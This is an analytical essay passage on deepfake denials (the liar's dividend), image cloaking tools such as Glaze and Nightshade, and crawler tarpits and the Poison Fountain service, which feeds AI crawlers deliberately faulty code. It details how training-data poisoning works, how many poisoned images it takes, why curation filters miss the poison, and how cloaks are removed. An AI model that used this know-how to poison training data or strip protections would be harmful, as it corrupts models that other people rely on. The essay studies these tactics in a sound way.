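*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Most participants read about the scandal, but some in two of the experiments watched a video instead. In four experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a denial written by the researchers. In one version of the denial,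 the politician said that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around. In the other, the politician blamed opponents and appealed to supporters. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

After written reports, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. Political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium effect. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Support rose among the other party's voters as well as the politician's own.

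Denials worked less well against video. They had no detectable effect in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, just after the 2022 elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

In one experiment on replies to a written report, the appeal to uncertainty won 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology. A plain denial that didn't mention misinformation fell between the two and was not reliably different from either. Schiff and colleagues accept that liars today may therefore gain little more than liars always have, although fakes may also have made plain denials more effective.

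The denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, though few participants trusted the media to begin with. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the journalists were right.

In the second experiment, the gain in support disappeared among participants who also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's denial. But without the fact-check, the gain in that comparison was only 0.08 standard deviations and borderline significant, so this is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that fact-checks cancel the dividend.

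It is less clear that the denials worked by making people doubt the story. In the fifth experiment, 44% of participants who saw no denial agreed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw one. The three earlier experiments that compared denial with silence used a vaguer question and found no effect on belief. The argument for jamming depends on readers discounting the accusation itself, but some of these participants may have supported the politician for other reasons.

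A later experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024, for *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in a German sample real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Those who then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the video a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at 4.4 out of 7 for one politician and 4.1 for the other, compared with about 3.0 among those who read an apology. The false claim also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. There was no group in which the politician stayed silent, so much of the difference may reflect the harm of apparently admitting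 to being drunk at work.

These experiments test the effect of denials and don't directly test flooding. Participants saw one true story and one response, and nobody had first published false stories about the politician. The politicians could rely on doubt that other people's fakes had already created, whereas someone who floods the record about themselves has to create that doubt and bear any harm the false claims cause. A direct test would vary how many false accusations participants see and whether they know about the flooding campaign, then present a new accusation that is true for some participants and false for others.

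Some evidence suggests that fakes can make people doubt real footage even when nobody issues a denial. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing Is Not Believing* that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones. During the 2026 Iran war, so many AI-generated videos circulated that people took a real video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu for a fake, according to the entry *Liar's dividend* on Kris Yotam's wiki. This supports the idea that a flood of fakes can weaken true evidence, but it doesn't show that the person the fakes are about benefits.

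### Harm from claims that people don't believe

A person could make every accusation against them doubtful and still harm their own reputation, because false claims can do damage even when people reject them. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested this on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In the American version, an altered video made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathize with the people who stormed the US Capitol. In the Dutch version, a moderate Christian Democrat seemed to give an extreme speech against immigration. Participants found the fakes much less believable than genuine videos, yet they thought less of the politicians after watching the fakes. The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician beforehand.

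Fact-checks made participants even less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. That is a serious problem for Pluto's plan, because announcing that the slander is false works much like a fact-check. But most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. A short campaign might therefore do its subject little lasting harm, while one that kept running could renew the damage.

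*Beyond Credibility* reports a similar result from an online experiment with 802 people. Participants rated a deepfake of a politician low in credibility, but it still left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician.

Repetition adds another risk. In a study of 8,070 people in eight countries, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore found that people were more likely to believe a deepfake's claim if they had seen the video before. Times Higher Education's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* (2025) reports that the effect was stronger among those who got their news mainly from social media. According to American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media*, Guy Grinfeld and colleagues found that people were also more likely to think a still image showed something real if they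 had seen it before, even if AI had generated it.

Pluto's design partly guards against this, because a reader who sees a thousand different insults once each doesn't become familiar with any one of them. But Krolik's posts multiplied without his help, and a jammer can't control which claims other people copy. Dislike might also build up across different claims. In the American half of the Hameleers experiment, watching the same fake twice did more harm to Pelosi's reputation without making the fake any more believable. It is an open question whether a variety of false claims has the same effect.

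### Hard cases

Jamming is most useful to people whose accusers are telling the truth. In the bribery example, the guilty official is 20 times as likely as the innocent one to be accused, so she gains far more from making accusations worthless as evidence. Some of the people who already pay to bury bad news are guilty. BuzzFeed News found that executives, doctors, criminals and a Russian oligarch had benefited from campaigns to manipulate search results. Governments also have a motive to bury true accusations, and they have far larger budgets.

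To separate some of these cases, Bishop and colleagues ask what danger to public health and safety would follow if the damaging information became hard to find, and whether people could counter that danger in another way. Obscuring the student teacher's photo would endanger nobody, whereas voters need to know about an official's bribes. But this test depends on people restraining themselves, because the software would obscure the photo and the bribes equally well. Bishop and colleagues also acknowledge that many people cannot afford such methods or don't know they exist.

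Victims of fake sexual images have a much stronger moral claim to protection, but jamming is a poor defense for them. Such images, including the videos of celebrities' faces in pornography that gave deepfakes their name, can humiliate people even if nobody believes they are real. Adding more fake sexual images would give strangers more to look at and share, and adding other false claims would leave the original images online. Removal at least deals with the material itself. Google delisted all 26 links that Krolik reported, although images from the complaint sites kept reappearing in his results.

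Jamming might help someone more if her real intimate images have leaked. If people know that convincing fakes of her are common, she can say that the real ones are fake too. This is a liar's dividend in the strict sense, since she would be denying true evidence, but few people would blame her.

The argument for jamming also depends on people reading the flood themselves, but many now read a machine's summary of it. Krolik and his colleague Kashmir Hill found an early example in Bing's results for a woman in Ohio who was the subject of many negative posts. Bing displayed the claim that she "is a liar and a cheater" in bold at the top of the page, in the same format it used for the fact that Barack Obama was the 44th president. Chatbots that search the web can also repeat false claims from web pages as fact.

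Someone who scrolls through thousands of contradictory insults may well conclude that they are nonsense, but someone who reads an AI system's one-line answer won't see the contradictions. If the system repeats whichever claim is most common, a slight imbalance in the flood could determine what people read about her. Even an accurate summary, that many people have accused her of many things, would hurt her if it left out that she had arranged the accusations herself.

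## Altering images so that models learn them wrongly

Image cloaking puts noise inside the true item itself, unlike search decoys and invented slander, which are separate false items placed beside the true ones. Software changes a picture so slightly that it looks the same to people, but a model learns something wrong from it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that cloaking is the main action against crawling and training that people discuss in Reddit communities devoted to the conflict over AI.

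Unlike a flood, a cloak can work even if the trainer collects only one artist's pictures, but the software has to compute a separate cloak for each picture. To defeat cloaks, the trainer has to remove the noise, and a method that works on one picture will probably work on many others.

### How a cloak works

An image model converts each picture into a long list of numbers, called its features, and pictures that the model treats as similar have similar features. Some patterns of tiny changes, which people hardly notice, move these numbers a long way. Cloaking software searches for a pattern that brings the features close to those of a very different target picture while keeping the visible change below a limit:

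choose *δ* to minimize *D*(Φ(*x* + *δ*), Φ(*t*)), subject to |*δ*| < *p*.

Here *x* is the original picture, *δ* the cloak and *t* the target picture. Φ converts a picture into features, and *D* is the distance between two sets of features. |*δ*| estimates how much change a person would see, and *p* is its upper limit. The software starts with a small cloak, then measures the distance and adjusts the cloak, typically several hundred times. Random noise of the same strength would move the features much less.

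The user seldom knows which model a stranger will train, so she computes the cloak using a publicly available model and hopes the cloak will also mislead other models.

### Fawkes and Glaze

Computer scientists at the University of Chicago built the best-known cloaking tools. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) was meant to protect people from companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion online photos for face recognition. Its target picture is a photo of somebody else. In one example, the software moves the features of Gwyneth Paltrow's photos toward those of Patrick Dempsey's. A model that learns from the cloaked photos associates her name with the wrong features, so it fails to recognize her when a street camera films her.

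Fawkes prevented recognition in at least 95% of cases in the main experiments, and in all cases against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. The perfect scores required a stronger type of cloak, since the ordinary type protected users in only 34% of cases against Amazon and never against Face++. Protection also fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photos in the training set were uncloaked. Shan and colleagues proposed flooding as one remedy, with users posting enough cloaked photos to outnumber the uncloaked ones.

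*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method for artists. Anyone with about 20 works by one artist can fine-tune an open image model (train it a little further) to imitate that artist's style. This took less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Fawkes' cloaks did not prevent this imitation, because they used much of the permitted change on features unrelated to style, such as the shapes of objects. Glaze therefore has an AI model redraw the artwork in another style and uses the result as the target. Since the two pictures show the same content, the cloak mostly alters the features that represent style.

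Artists judged Glaze's protection successful in about 93% of cases, compared with under 5% when the imitator had trained on uncloaked art. The success rate was 87% when only a quarter of the artist's work was cloaked, and it stayed above 85% against the countermeasures tested, including noise and compression. An ugly imitation counted as a success for Glaze, even if the style was right.

### Nightshade

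Fawkes and Glaze are meant to protect the person who uses them, while Nightshade is meant to damage any model trained on the images it alters, for everyone who uses that model. For example, it can alter a photo of a dog so that its features resemble those of a cat, though the photo still looks like a dog and has an accurate caption. After training on enough such photos, the model draws cats when people ask for dogs.

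*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that only a small share of the hundreds of millions of pictures used to train an image model show any one thing. In a widely used collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns checked each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images. Poisoning a model can therefore take fewer than the millions of images many people had assumed, because the poisoner has to outweigh only the clean images of one concept. Those clean images vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas Nightshade's images all push the model in the same direction.

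Fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to corrupt a concept in Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest model in its series. With 50 images, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. The damage spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also corrupted "puppy" and "husky".

This small number depends on how the researchers trained the model. They updated a finished model with 100,000 clean images, so 100 poisoned ones made up about 0.1% of the new data. When they trained a different model from scratch, the attack needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. The collection of 600 million has about 620,000 images related to "dragon". If the same ratio held, corrupting "dragon" would take about 12,000 poisoned images. A large group of artists could supply that many, but a single artist would find it hard.

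Shan and colleagues also report that poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each made the whole model worse than an image generator from 2017. But those 25,000 poisoned images were a fifth of the training data, alongside 100,000 clean ones. No group of artists could poison a fifth of a collection of hundreds of millions of images.

### Removing the noise

Glaze did worse in later testing than its early results suggested. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned a model on 18 cloaked works by each of ten artists. People then compared its pictures with imitations by a model trained on the same artists' uncloaked work. People would prefer the pictures from cloaked art 50% of the time if cloaking made no difference, and close to 0% of the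 time if it gave strong protection.

The most effective countermeasure, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to the cloaked picture and then runs it through a standard AI tool for enlarging images. The tool removes the noise as it redraws the picture, and removes much of the cloak with it. For each of the three protection tools, people preferred the imitation from cloaked art in more than 40% of comparisons for the median artist, which is close to no protection. The Glaze researchers had tested a similar method that used compression instead of noise, and it had failed.

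Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to remove it. When forgers used a common fine-tuning script, people preferred imitations made from cloaked art over those made from uncloaked art 30% of the time. Glaze's original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%, but it used a slightly different script, and artists can't control which script a forger uses.

Hönig and colleagues used online workers as judges because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose flaws in the tools. Artists might have noticed faults that the workers missed, but an artist can still lose commissions to an imitation that satisfies ordinary buyers.

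The Glaze developers confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly affected the first version of their tool, but said that it also destroys details of the original image, so it harms textured work and faces more than flat areas of color. They first tested their own implementation of the attack, and later acknowledged that the original code produced better images. After Hönig and colleagues found that version 2.0 did not resist the attack, the developers released version 2.1 to counter it.

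The developers also rejected the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none, comparing Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which people update as new threats appear. The comparison is only partly right, because an updated Glaze protects new pictures, but neither the artist nor the developers can update the copies that other people have already downloaded.

Anyone can run Nightshade on their own pictures and compare the results with the originals. A later attack, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), used poisoned examples made this way to train a model that recognizes a poisoned picture, estimates the noise and removes it. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images with no false alarms, while the filters that Nightshade's makers had tested found less than half. One model could also recognize the noise of several tools. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations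 in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the noise from Glaze and Nightshade is barely visible to people but easy to detect because it has a regular structure.

At that detection rate, a filter misses one poisoned image in 5,000. Someone who needs 100 poisoned images in a training set would have to get 500,000 into the raw collection.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary AI models for altering pictures can remove cloaks, and warns that the threat may grow as those models improve. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) studies another weakness. The copier may clean the picture and then use a different model from the one the software computed the cloak for.

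Defenders have also made some progress. *BlurGuard* (2025) describes noise that relies little on fine detail, which cleaning methods tend to remove. The noise withstood all seven methods tested, while older protections failed. But BlurGuard mainly defends against AI editing of pictures, and none of the seven methods was designed to defeat it. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) proposes that image generators check protected pictures for tampering and refuse to use those that fail. The check caught every attempt in the tests. But this works only if the generator's operator cooperates, and a forger who runs an open model on their own computer can skip the check.

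### The timing argument

The most general objection to cloaking is older than Glaze. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, based it on the order in which the two sides act:

1. The user chooses a cloak and publishes the photo.
2. A company copies the photo, and the user can no longer change that copy.
3. The company chooses how to train its model, and can choose again whenever a better method appears.

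The cloak therefore fails if the company finds even one method that defeats it while the person's face is still recognizable. Better cloaks don't solve this, because the company can ignore new photos and train on the old ones. Search decoys have the same weakness once a company has stored them.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on photos of 530 celebrities. A standard model misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and people with cloaked photos 55% to 77% of the time. They then ran the cloaking tools on other people's photos and trained the model to recognize faces despite the cloaks. After that, cloaked photos gave people no more protection than uncloaked ones.

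A company could also succeed by waiting. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the model it was designed to fool. An update in April 2021 completely defeated its target model but failed against MagFace, a model published the month before. Switching to the update did not protect people who had already used the old version. When half of a person's photos had the old cloak and half had the new one, even the update's target model had an error rate of only 6%.

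Most people also have uncloaked photos online already, and a single one was enough to break the protection. A company could avoid cloaked photos by using only those posted before the tools existed.

The argument is somewhat weaker for art. A face recognition model only has to choose the right name, so a weakened cloak may have no effect on the result, but whatever remains of a cloak can still distort an image generator's output. When the Glaze researchers trained a model to resist their cloaks, artists still rated the protection successful more than 88% of the time. Glaze therefore holds up better against one of the attacks on Fawkes, but noisy upscaling gets around the cloaks by removing the noise before training.

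Some artists also have less to lose if the protection is defeated years later. More than 81% of those in the Glaze survey said their style had changed over their careers, and half of these were less worried about theft of their old styles. A way to defeat the protection that arrives in five years doesn't help a forger who wants to take an illustrator's commissions this year, though the delay would hardly matter to a company building a permanent archive of faces.

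The user can also benefit from moving second. If she wears specially patterned glasses to avoid being recognized on camera, the company has already chosen its model, so she can adapt to it. But she has to wear the glasses wherever there might be a camera.

### What cloaking can still do

Cloaking can still deter casual copying. In the test by Hönig and colleagues, Glaze reduced the quality of imitations by a forger who did not try to remove it, though less than its makers claimed. The Glaze project keeps its code secret to make attacks harder. Secrecy helps only until someone publishes an easy removal tool, and noisy upscaling already requires little skill.

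The case for using cloaking against large companies is that it raises their costs. Nightshade's makers argue that a company would have to check millions or billions of images for poison. They add that artists would benefit even if a company detected and discarded their poisoned images, because it would no longer be training on them. LightShed weakens this second argument, since a company could clean the images and train on them anyway. The company would then have deliberately removed a sign that the artist objected, which may matter in a dispute over consent even if the cloak has no technical effect.

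These benefits have to outweigh the risk that people trust the tools too much. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry about people who would never have posted their photos without Fawkes and are now less private than before. Artists often have less choice about posting. Nearly all the artists in the Glaze survey posted their work online, and 53% of these had cut back or expected to. Over half of that group thought this would significantly affect their careers. For an artist who has to post anyway, a cloak offers some protection but slightly reduces image quality. If it persuades her to post work she would otherwise have kept offline, she may be worse off.

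Whether artists can judge this depends on what the makers tell them. The Glaze project warns on its page that the tool is "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry", but in July 2026 the page listed only two known attacks and omitted LightShed.

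## Feeding false text and code to AI crawlers

Website owners can send different pages to different visitors, whereas an artist who cloaks a picture has to show everyone the altered version. Since 2025 some owners have shown people the real site and sent AI crawlers an endless supply of false text or code. People rarely see the false pages, so the pages don't have to look right to a person. They only have to keep a crawler downloading or, if the owner wants to damage a model, get through the filters applied to crawled data before training.

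### Ignored rules, heavy traffic and lost visitors

Website owners use a file named robots.txt to list the pages that each crawler may visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, but many owners have used it to try to keep AI companies out. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers went from almost nonexistent to covering more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites in the training collections studied. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a small but growing number of sites instead explicitly invite AI crawlers.

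The evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is mixed. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days, varying the rules in controlled tests. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. But *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study in which the major AI crawlers generally respected the rules, and another that attributed some violations to spoofing, where a bot uses another bot's name.

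*Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for an invented company, with a valid robots.txt file, a practically endless number of pages and no limits on bots. OpenAI's GPTBot requested about 151 million pages and fetched robots.txt five times, while Anthropic's ClaudeBot requested 63 million pages and fetched it 244,916 times. OpenAI may still have followed the rules, because its search crawler fetched robots.txt almost 195,000 times and the company's crawlers may share what one of them reads.

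Crawlers also cost money to serve. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that the bandwidth used for images and video on Wikipedia and its sister sites had risen 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting pictures for AI models. Bots accounted for 65% of the most expensive traffic. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs these sites, explains that human readers mostly want popular pages, which nearby servers store. Crawlers visit every page, so more of their requests must go to a main data center.

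Smaller institutions have less capacity to handle such traffic. In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, Weinberg (2025) found that bots disrupt many but not all online heritage collections, and that most operators don't recognize the traffic until it affects their service. Tori Noble defended open scraping in Techdirt because journalists and archives also depend on it, but concedes that AI bots sometimes take sites offline.

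Publishers also complain that AI companies use their work without payment and send fewer readers back. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15% when it did not. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits with a summary. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and *terms.txt* points out that Pew worked out which searches had summaries by running them again later.

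Most website owners who object to AI crawlers block them. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to do so. But a crawler's operator can tell that a site has blocked it and may try again under another name.

### Tarpits

The best-known tarpit is Nepenthes, which a programmer using the pseudonym Aaron B released in January 2025 and named after a carnivorous plant. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Nepenthes answers each request with a new page whose links all lead back into Nepenthes, so a crawler that follows them never runs out of pages to fetch. It also deliberately serves the pages very slowly.

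A Markov chain generates the text by picking each word based on which words followed the preceding ones in a sample of real writing. As a result, a few words in a row read like English, but the page as a whole makes no sense.

Aaron B suggests two uses. A site owner can add so many false addresses that a crawler is unlikely to reach the real pages, which is chaff in the original sense. An owner with bandwidth to spare can also set a trap just to waste AI companies' resources. Aaron B's motives were political and included a wish to cause "real pain to those above".

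Iocaine, another tarpit from the same month, is used with software that sorts a website's visitors. The software sends suspected AI crawlers straight to the false pages, so they don't have to follow a link into the maze first. *iocaine 2.0.0*, its developer's description, describes the program as "purely about generating garbage" and not meant to slow crawlers. Crawlers get the false pages only if the sorting software recognizes them. When Alibaba's crawler visited the site that Silvers built, it identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and falsely indicated that it had come from Google, so software that sorted visitors by name would have sent it the real pages.

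Cloudflare began offering a version of this defense to ordinary customers in March 2025. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that AI crawlers send the company's network more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1% of all the requests it sees. When Cloudflare detects unauthorized crawling on a site that has opted in, it adds links that human visitors cannot see, which lead to a set of AI-generated pages. To avoid spreading misinformation, Cloudflare fills these pages with real scientific facts unrelated to the site, so a model trained on them would learn some ordinary science.

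The labyrinth also identifies bots. Cloudflare reasons that no human would go four links deep into the false pages, so it records any visitor that does and uses that record to spot the same bot on other customers' sites. The pages work somewhat like honeywords, decoy passwords that set off an alarm when a thief tries one. Cloudflare still offered the tool in August 2026, according to its documentation page *AI Labyrinth*.

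Someone claiming to run an AI company said crawlers can easily avoid a trap like Nepenthes. Aaron B replied, citing several million lines of server logs, that even Google's crawler had been caught in it.

As part of their November 2026 study of opposition to AI, Zhang and colleagues at the German research center CISPA crawled a copy of Iocaine and an ordinary site with the same page size and number of links per page. The crawl of the ordinary site ended after 395 requests. On Iocaine, each request yielded about four new addresses, and 5,053 were still waiting when the researchers stopped the crawl at 1,500 requests. A crawler stops requesting pages from such a site only if the crawler's operator has set a limit.

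Some operators' limits appear to be very loose. The invented company's site served a billion requests for 969 million different addresses in five months, but the cost to AI companies was probably small. At the rate Cloudflare reported in 2025, AI crawlers would send its network about 7.5 trillion requests in five months, 7,500 times as many as this site received. Tarpits could noticeably raise the cost of crawling only if a great many sites ran them.

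Tarpits also strain their owners' servers. Alibaba's crawler overwhelmed the invented company's server, which ran on donated equipment and was answering 1,500 requests a second at its peak. Nepenthes' slow replies reduce this burden, since a crawler waiting for one page isn't requesting another. Critics object that tarpits waste electricity. In Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, Aaron B answers that AI companies would do the same environmental damage without tarpits, and hopes the extra cost will push companies to ask permission or pay.

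### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a web service that appeared around the turn of 2026, is meant to damage the models trained on crawled data, whereas tarpits mainly waste crawlers' time and bandwidth. The service generates fluent text and code that looks functional, both with deliberate errors. Participating sites forward crawlers' requests to it and return its output, so the false material appears to come from many unrelated sites.

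Poison Fountain's makers say on its website that they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species". They continue, "In response to this threat we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." In *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore (2026) recounts that an insider told The Register the project's members work for major American AI companies. The insider argued that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread worldwide, and said, "What's left is weapons." Unlike the owners who want payment or lower server bills, the makers would gain nothing from a licensing deal.

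A commenter posted a sample of the output in *Poison Fountain*, a discussion that atomic128 started on the forum Hacker News in January 2026. The sample is a short, neatly formatted and commented program that calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite. It gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometers instead of about 6,371, and it subtracts the satellite's altitude from the radius instead of adding it. The commenter asked whether readers could find the errors at a glance, without looking anything up.

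Poison Fountain depends heavily on one person. Its developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each took effect at every participating site without the owners doing anything. The frequent changes make the poison harder to learn to recognize, but the automatic updates mean that owners are publishing material they have never seen. One Hacker News commenter warned that somebody could use the arrangement to make them host much worse things than faulty code.

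Few people seem to be involved so far. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dated from November 2022 to June 2026. They searched the posts for 46 known tools and actions, then used a language model to pick out those that discussed a concrete action against AI. Of the 3,312 they found, 151 (4.6%) concerned data poisoning and 64 concerned tarpits. The search missed most actions that don't involve a named tool, such as opting out of training, so the real share of poisoning is probably lower. (The researchers counted Nightshade as image cloaking.)

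Poison Fountain's community accounted for 59 of the 151 posts. The service's developer started more than half of the community's threads with a known author and wrote almost a quarter of its comments. In communities devoted to the conflict over AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. But people who posted about actions such as using these tools were less likely to post toxic content than others who posted equally often in the same community.

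### Filters check form, not truth

Poison Fountain can damage a model only if a crawler fetches its output and a curation pipeline keeps it. Zhang and colleagues tested both steps. In August 2026 they collected 2,000 responses from the service, and three researchers checked a sample of 322 for false facts, broken logic and misused or nonexistent functions. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text.

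The researchers then ran the material through four published curation pipelines. The code pipeline, StarCoder2, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of raw code from GitHub. In the earlier formula, *f* is 0.936 and *t* is 0.950, so the filter hardly changes the proportion of poison. If 1% of the files were poisoned before filtering, 0.99% would be afterward. The filter was no better at removing the faulty files within the poison, since 65.2% of the audited code that passed was defective.

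StarCoder2's data pipeline checks properties such as a file's structure and whether it duplicates another file. Poison Fountain's code does well on such checks because 99.7% of it is syntactically valid. The pipeline does not check whether a program gives the right answer, so it cannot detect errors such as subtracting an altitude instead of adding it.

The three text pipelines gave very different results:

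| Material | Kept by C4 | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes text (modeled on web pages) | 3.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine text | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DCLM-baseline removed nearly all the poison but also nearly everything else, so its high removal rate doesn't show that it is a good defense. C4 and FineWeb kept a larger share of the poison than of ordinary web pages, mainly because only 28.1% of the web pages were in English. If all the surviving web pages were English, C4 kept about 54% of the English pages and FineWeb about 31%. On that assumption, C4 kept poison at nearly the same rate as English pages, while FineWeb kept poison at less than half the rate of English pages.

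Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, and FineWeb removed real documentation at an even higher rate. Most of the removals came from a single rule about the form of words, so FineWeb's better result doesn't mean that it detected the errors.

Some pipelines also use a small model trained to recognize good writing. Such models score fluent technical text highly whether or not it is true. When the researchers applied DCLM-baseline's quality model on its own, it rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

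The pipelines removed most tarpit text, which is much cruder, but the form of the page again mattered a great deal. The researchers rebuilt one blogger's homemade tarpit and changed one feature of its layout or style at a time, using meaningless Markov text in every version. FineWeb kept between none and more than nine-tenths of the pages, depending on the version.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with three older kinds of poison that other researchers had already shown to change a model's behavior. The pipelines kept the poisoned documents about as often as clean versions of the same documents, and the rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

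The findings apply to public pipelines, and commercial developers may filter more carefully. The 93.6% figure also applies only if the code gets into the collection. StarCoder2 takes its code from public code repositories, while Poison Fountain serves web pages, so someone would have to upload the poisoned code to a repository. One tool already automates this, but the study doesn't show how much has arrived that way.

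### What crawlers have collected

Commercial AI companies don't publish what their crawlers store, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public web archive used in many training datasets. They checked it for eight sites that Reddit users had publicly identified as serving such material. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' own developers run these three sites. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in the archive.

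The count is certainly incomplete. The researchers left out 4,353 documents in the archive from two other sites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed those sites. The count would also miss sites whose owners run such tools without telling anyone.

The researchers found one false page, generated by Nepenthes, in the public version of FineWeb, a finished training collection. They had searched two of the crawls behind it, which together contributed more than 443 million documents. The page includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch" in a sentence about the population of Las Vegas, yet FineWeb's language filter was 98.5% confident that the page was English. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those two crawls. In laboratory tests, FineWeb's filters kept about 3% of such pages, so about one of the 36 would be expected to get through.

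Poison Fountain began too late to appear in that version of FineWeb, which covers crawls up to June 2025. Its 14 archived documents are a tiny amount, but ten of them contained code, and all ten passed StarCoder2's filter. The researchers did not train a model on any of this material, so the study can't show whether it does harm. That depends on how much false data a model can train on without getting worse.

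### The case against poisoning

Many commenters in the discussion that atomic128 started thought Poison Fountain would fail. One suggested that developers could block the sites involved. Zhang and colleagues found all three captured sites through public posts, and they recommend that developers watch for such posts. A site that passes on the poison without saying so would be harder to find. But an owner who joined only to keep her work out of training sets would welcome being blocked, much as Nissenbaum welcomed the idea of ad networks discarding AdNauseam's users.

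Other commenters proposed detecting the poison itself. A list of known false documents would not help much, because the service writes a new one for each request, and 98.0% of the 2,000 collected responses were unique. One commenter argued that standard statistical measures of text would still catch it. The study's results give some reason to doubt this. Poison Fountain's text was more predictable than real web text by a common measure, so a filter that rejects improbable writing would be more likely to keep it than the real text.

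A filter trained on the poison might work better. Anyone can request as many training examples from the service as they like, and LightShed was trained to detect Nightshade in the same way. Each new version of the poison could weaken the filter, but developers can later update the filter and apply it to everything they have stored. They can also use copies of the web made before the poison existed.

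Another suggestion was to ask a language model whether each document makes sense. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human auditors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.92. The models tested included the small GPT-5.4-mini. The strongest models of late 2026 might do much better, but using them to read an entire web crawl would be expensive.

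Developers can check code more directly by running it. The satellite program would fail at once because it subtracts the altitude and then tries to compute an angle whose sine is greater than 1, which is impossible. If the wrong radius were the only error, the program would run and give an answer of about 68.5 degrees instead of 67. A developer would need a test with the correct answer to catch that error, and much of the code on the web comes without such a test.

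Some skeptics think the false data that gets through matters little, because much of the recent progress in coding comes from a later stage of training, in which a model writes programs and a computer checks whether they work. False web pages don't affect those checks. Another commenter replied that developers still have to retrain the underlying model on recent data to keep it current, so poisoning would at least make curation more expensive.

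Filtering also removes legitimate data. One commenter argued that a filter strict enough to reject all poison would leave too little data to train on. FineWeb's filtering removed 87% of the poison but more than 99% of the real technical documentation.

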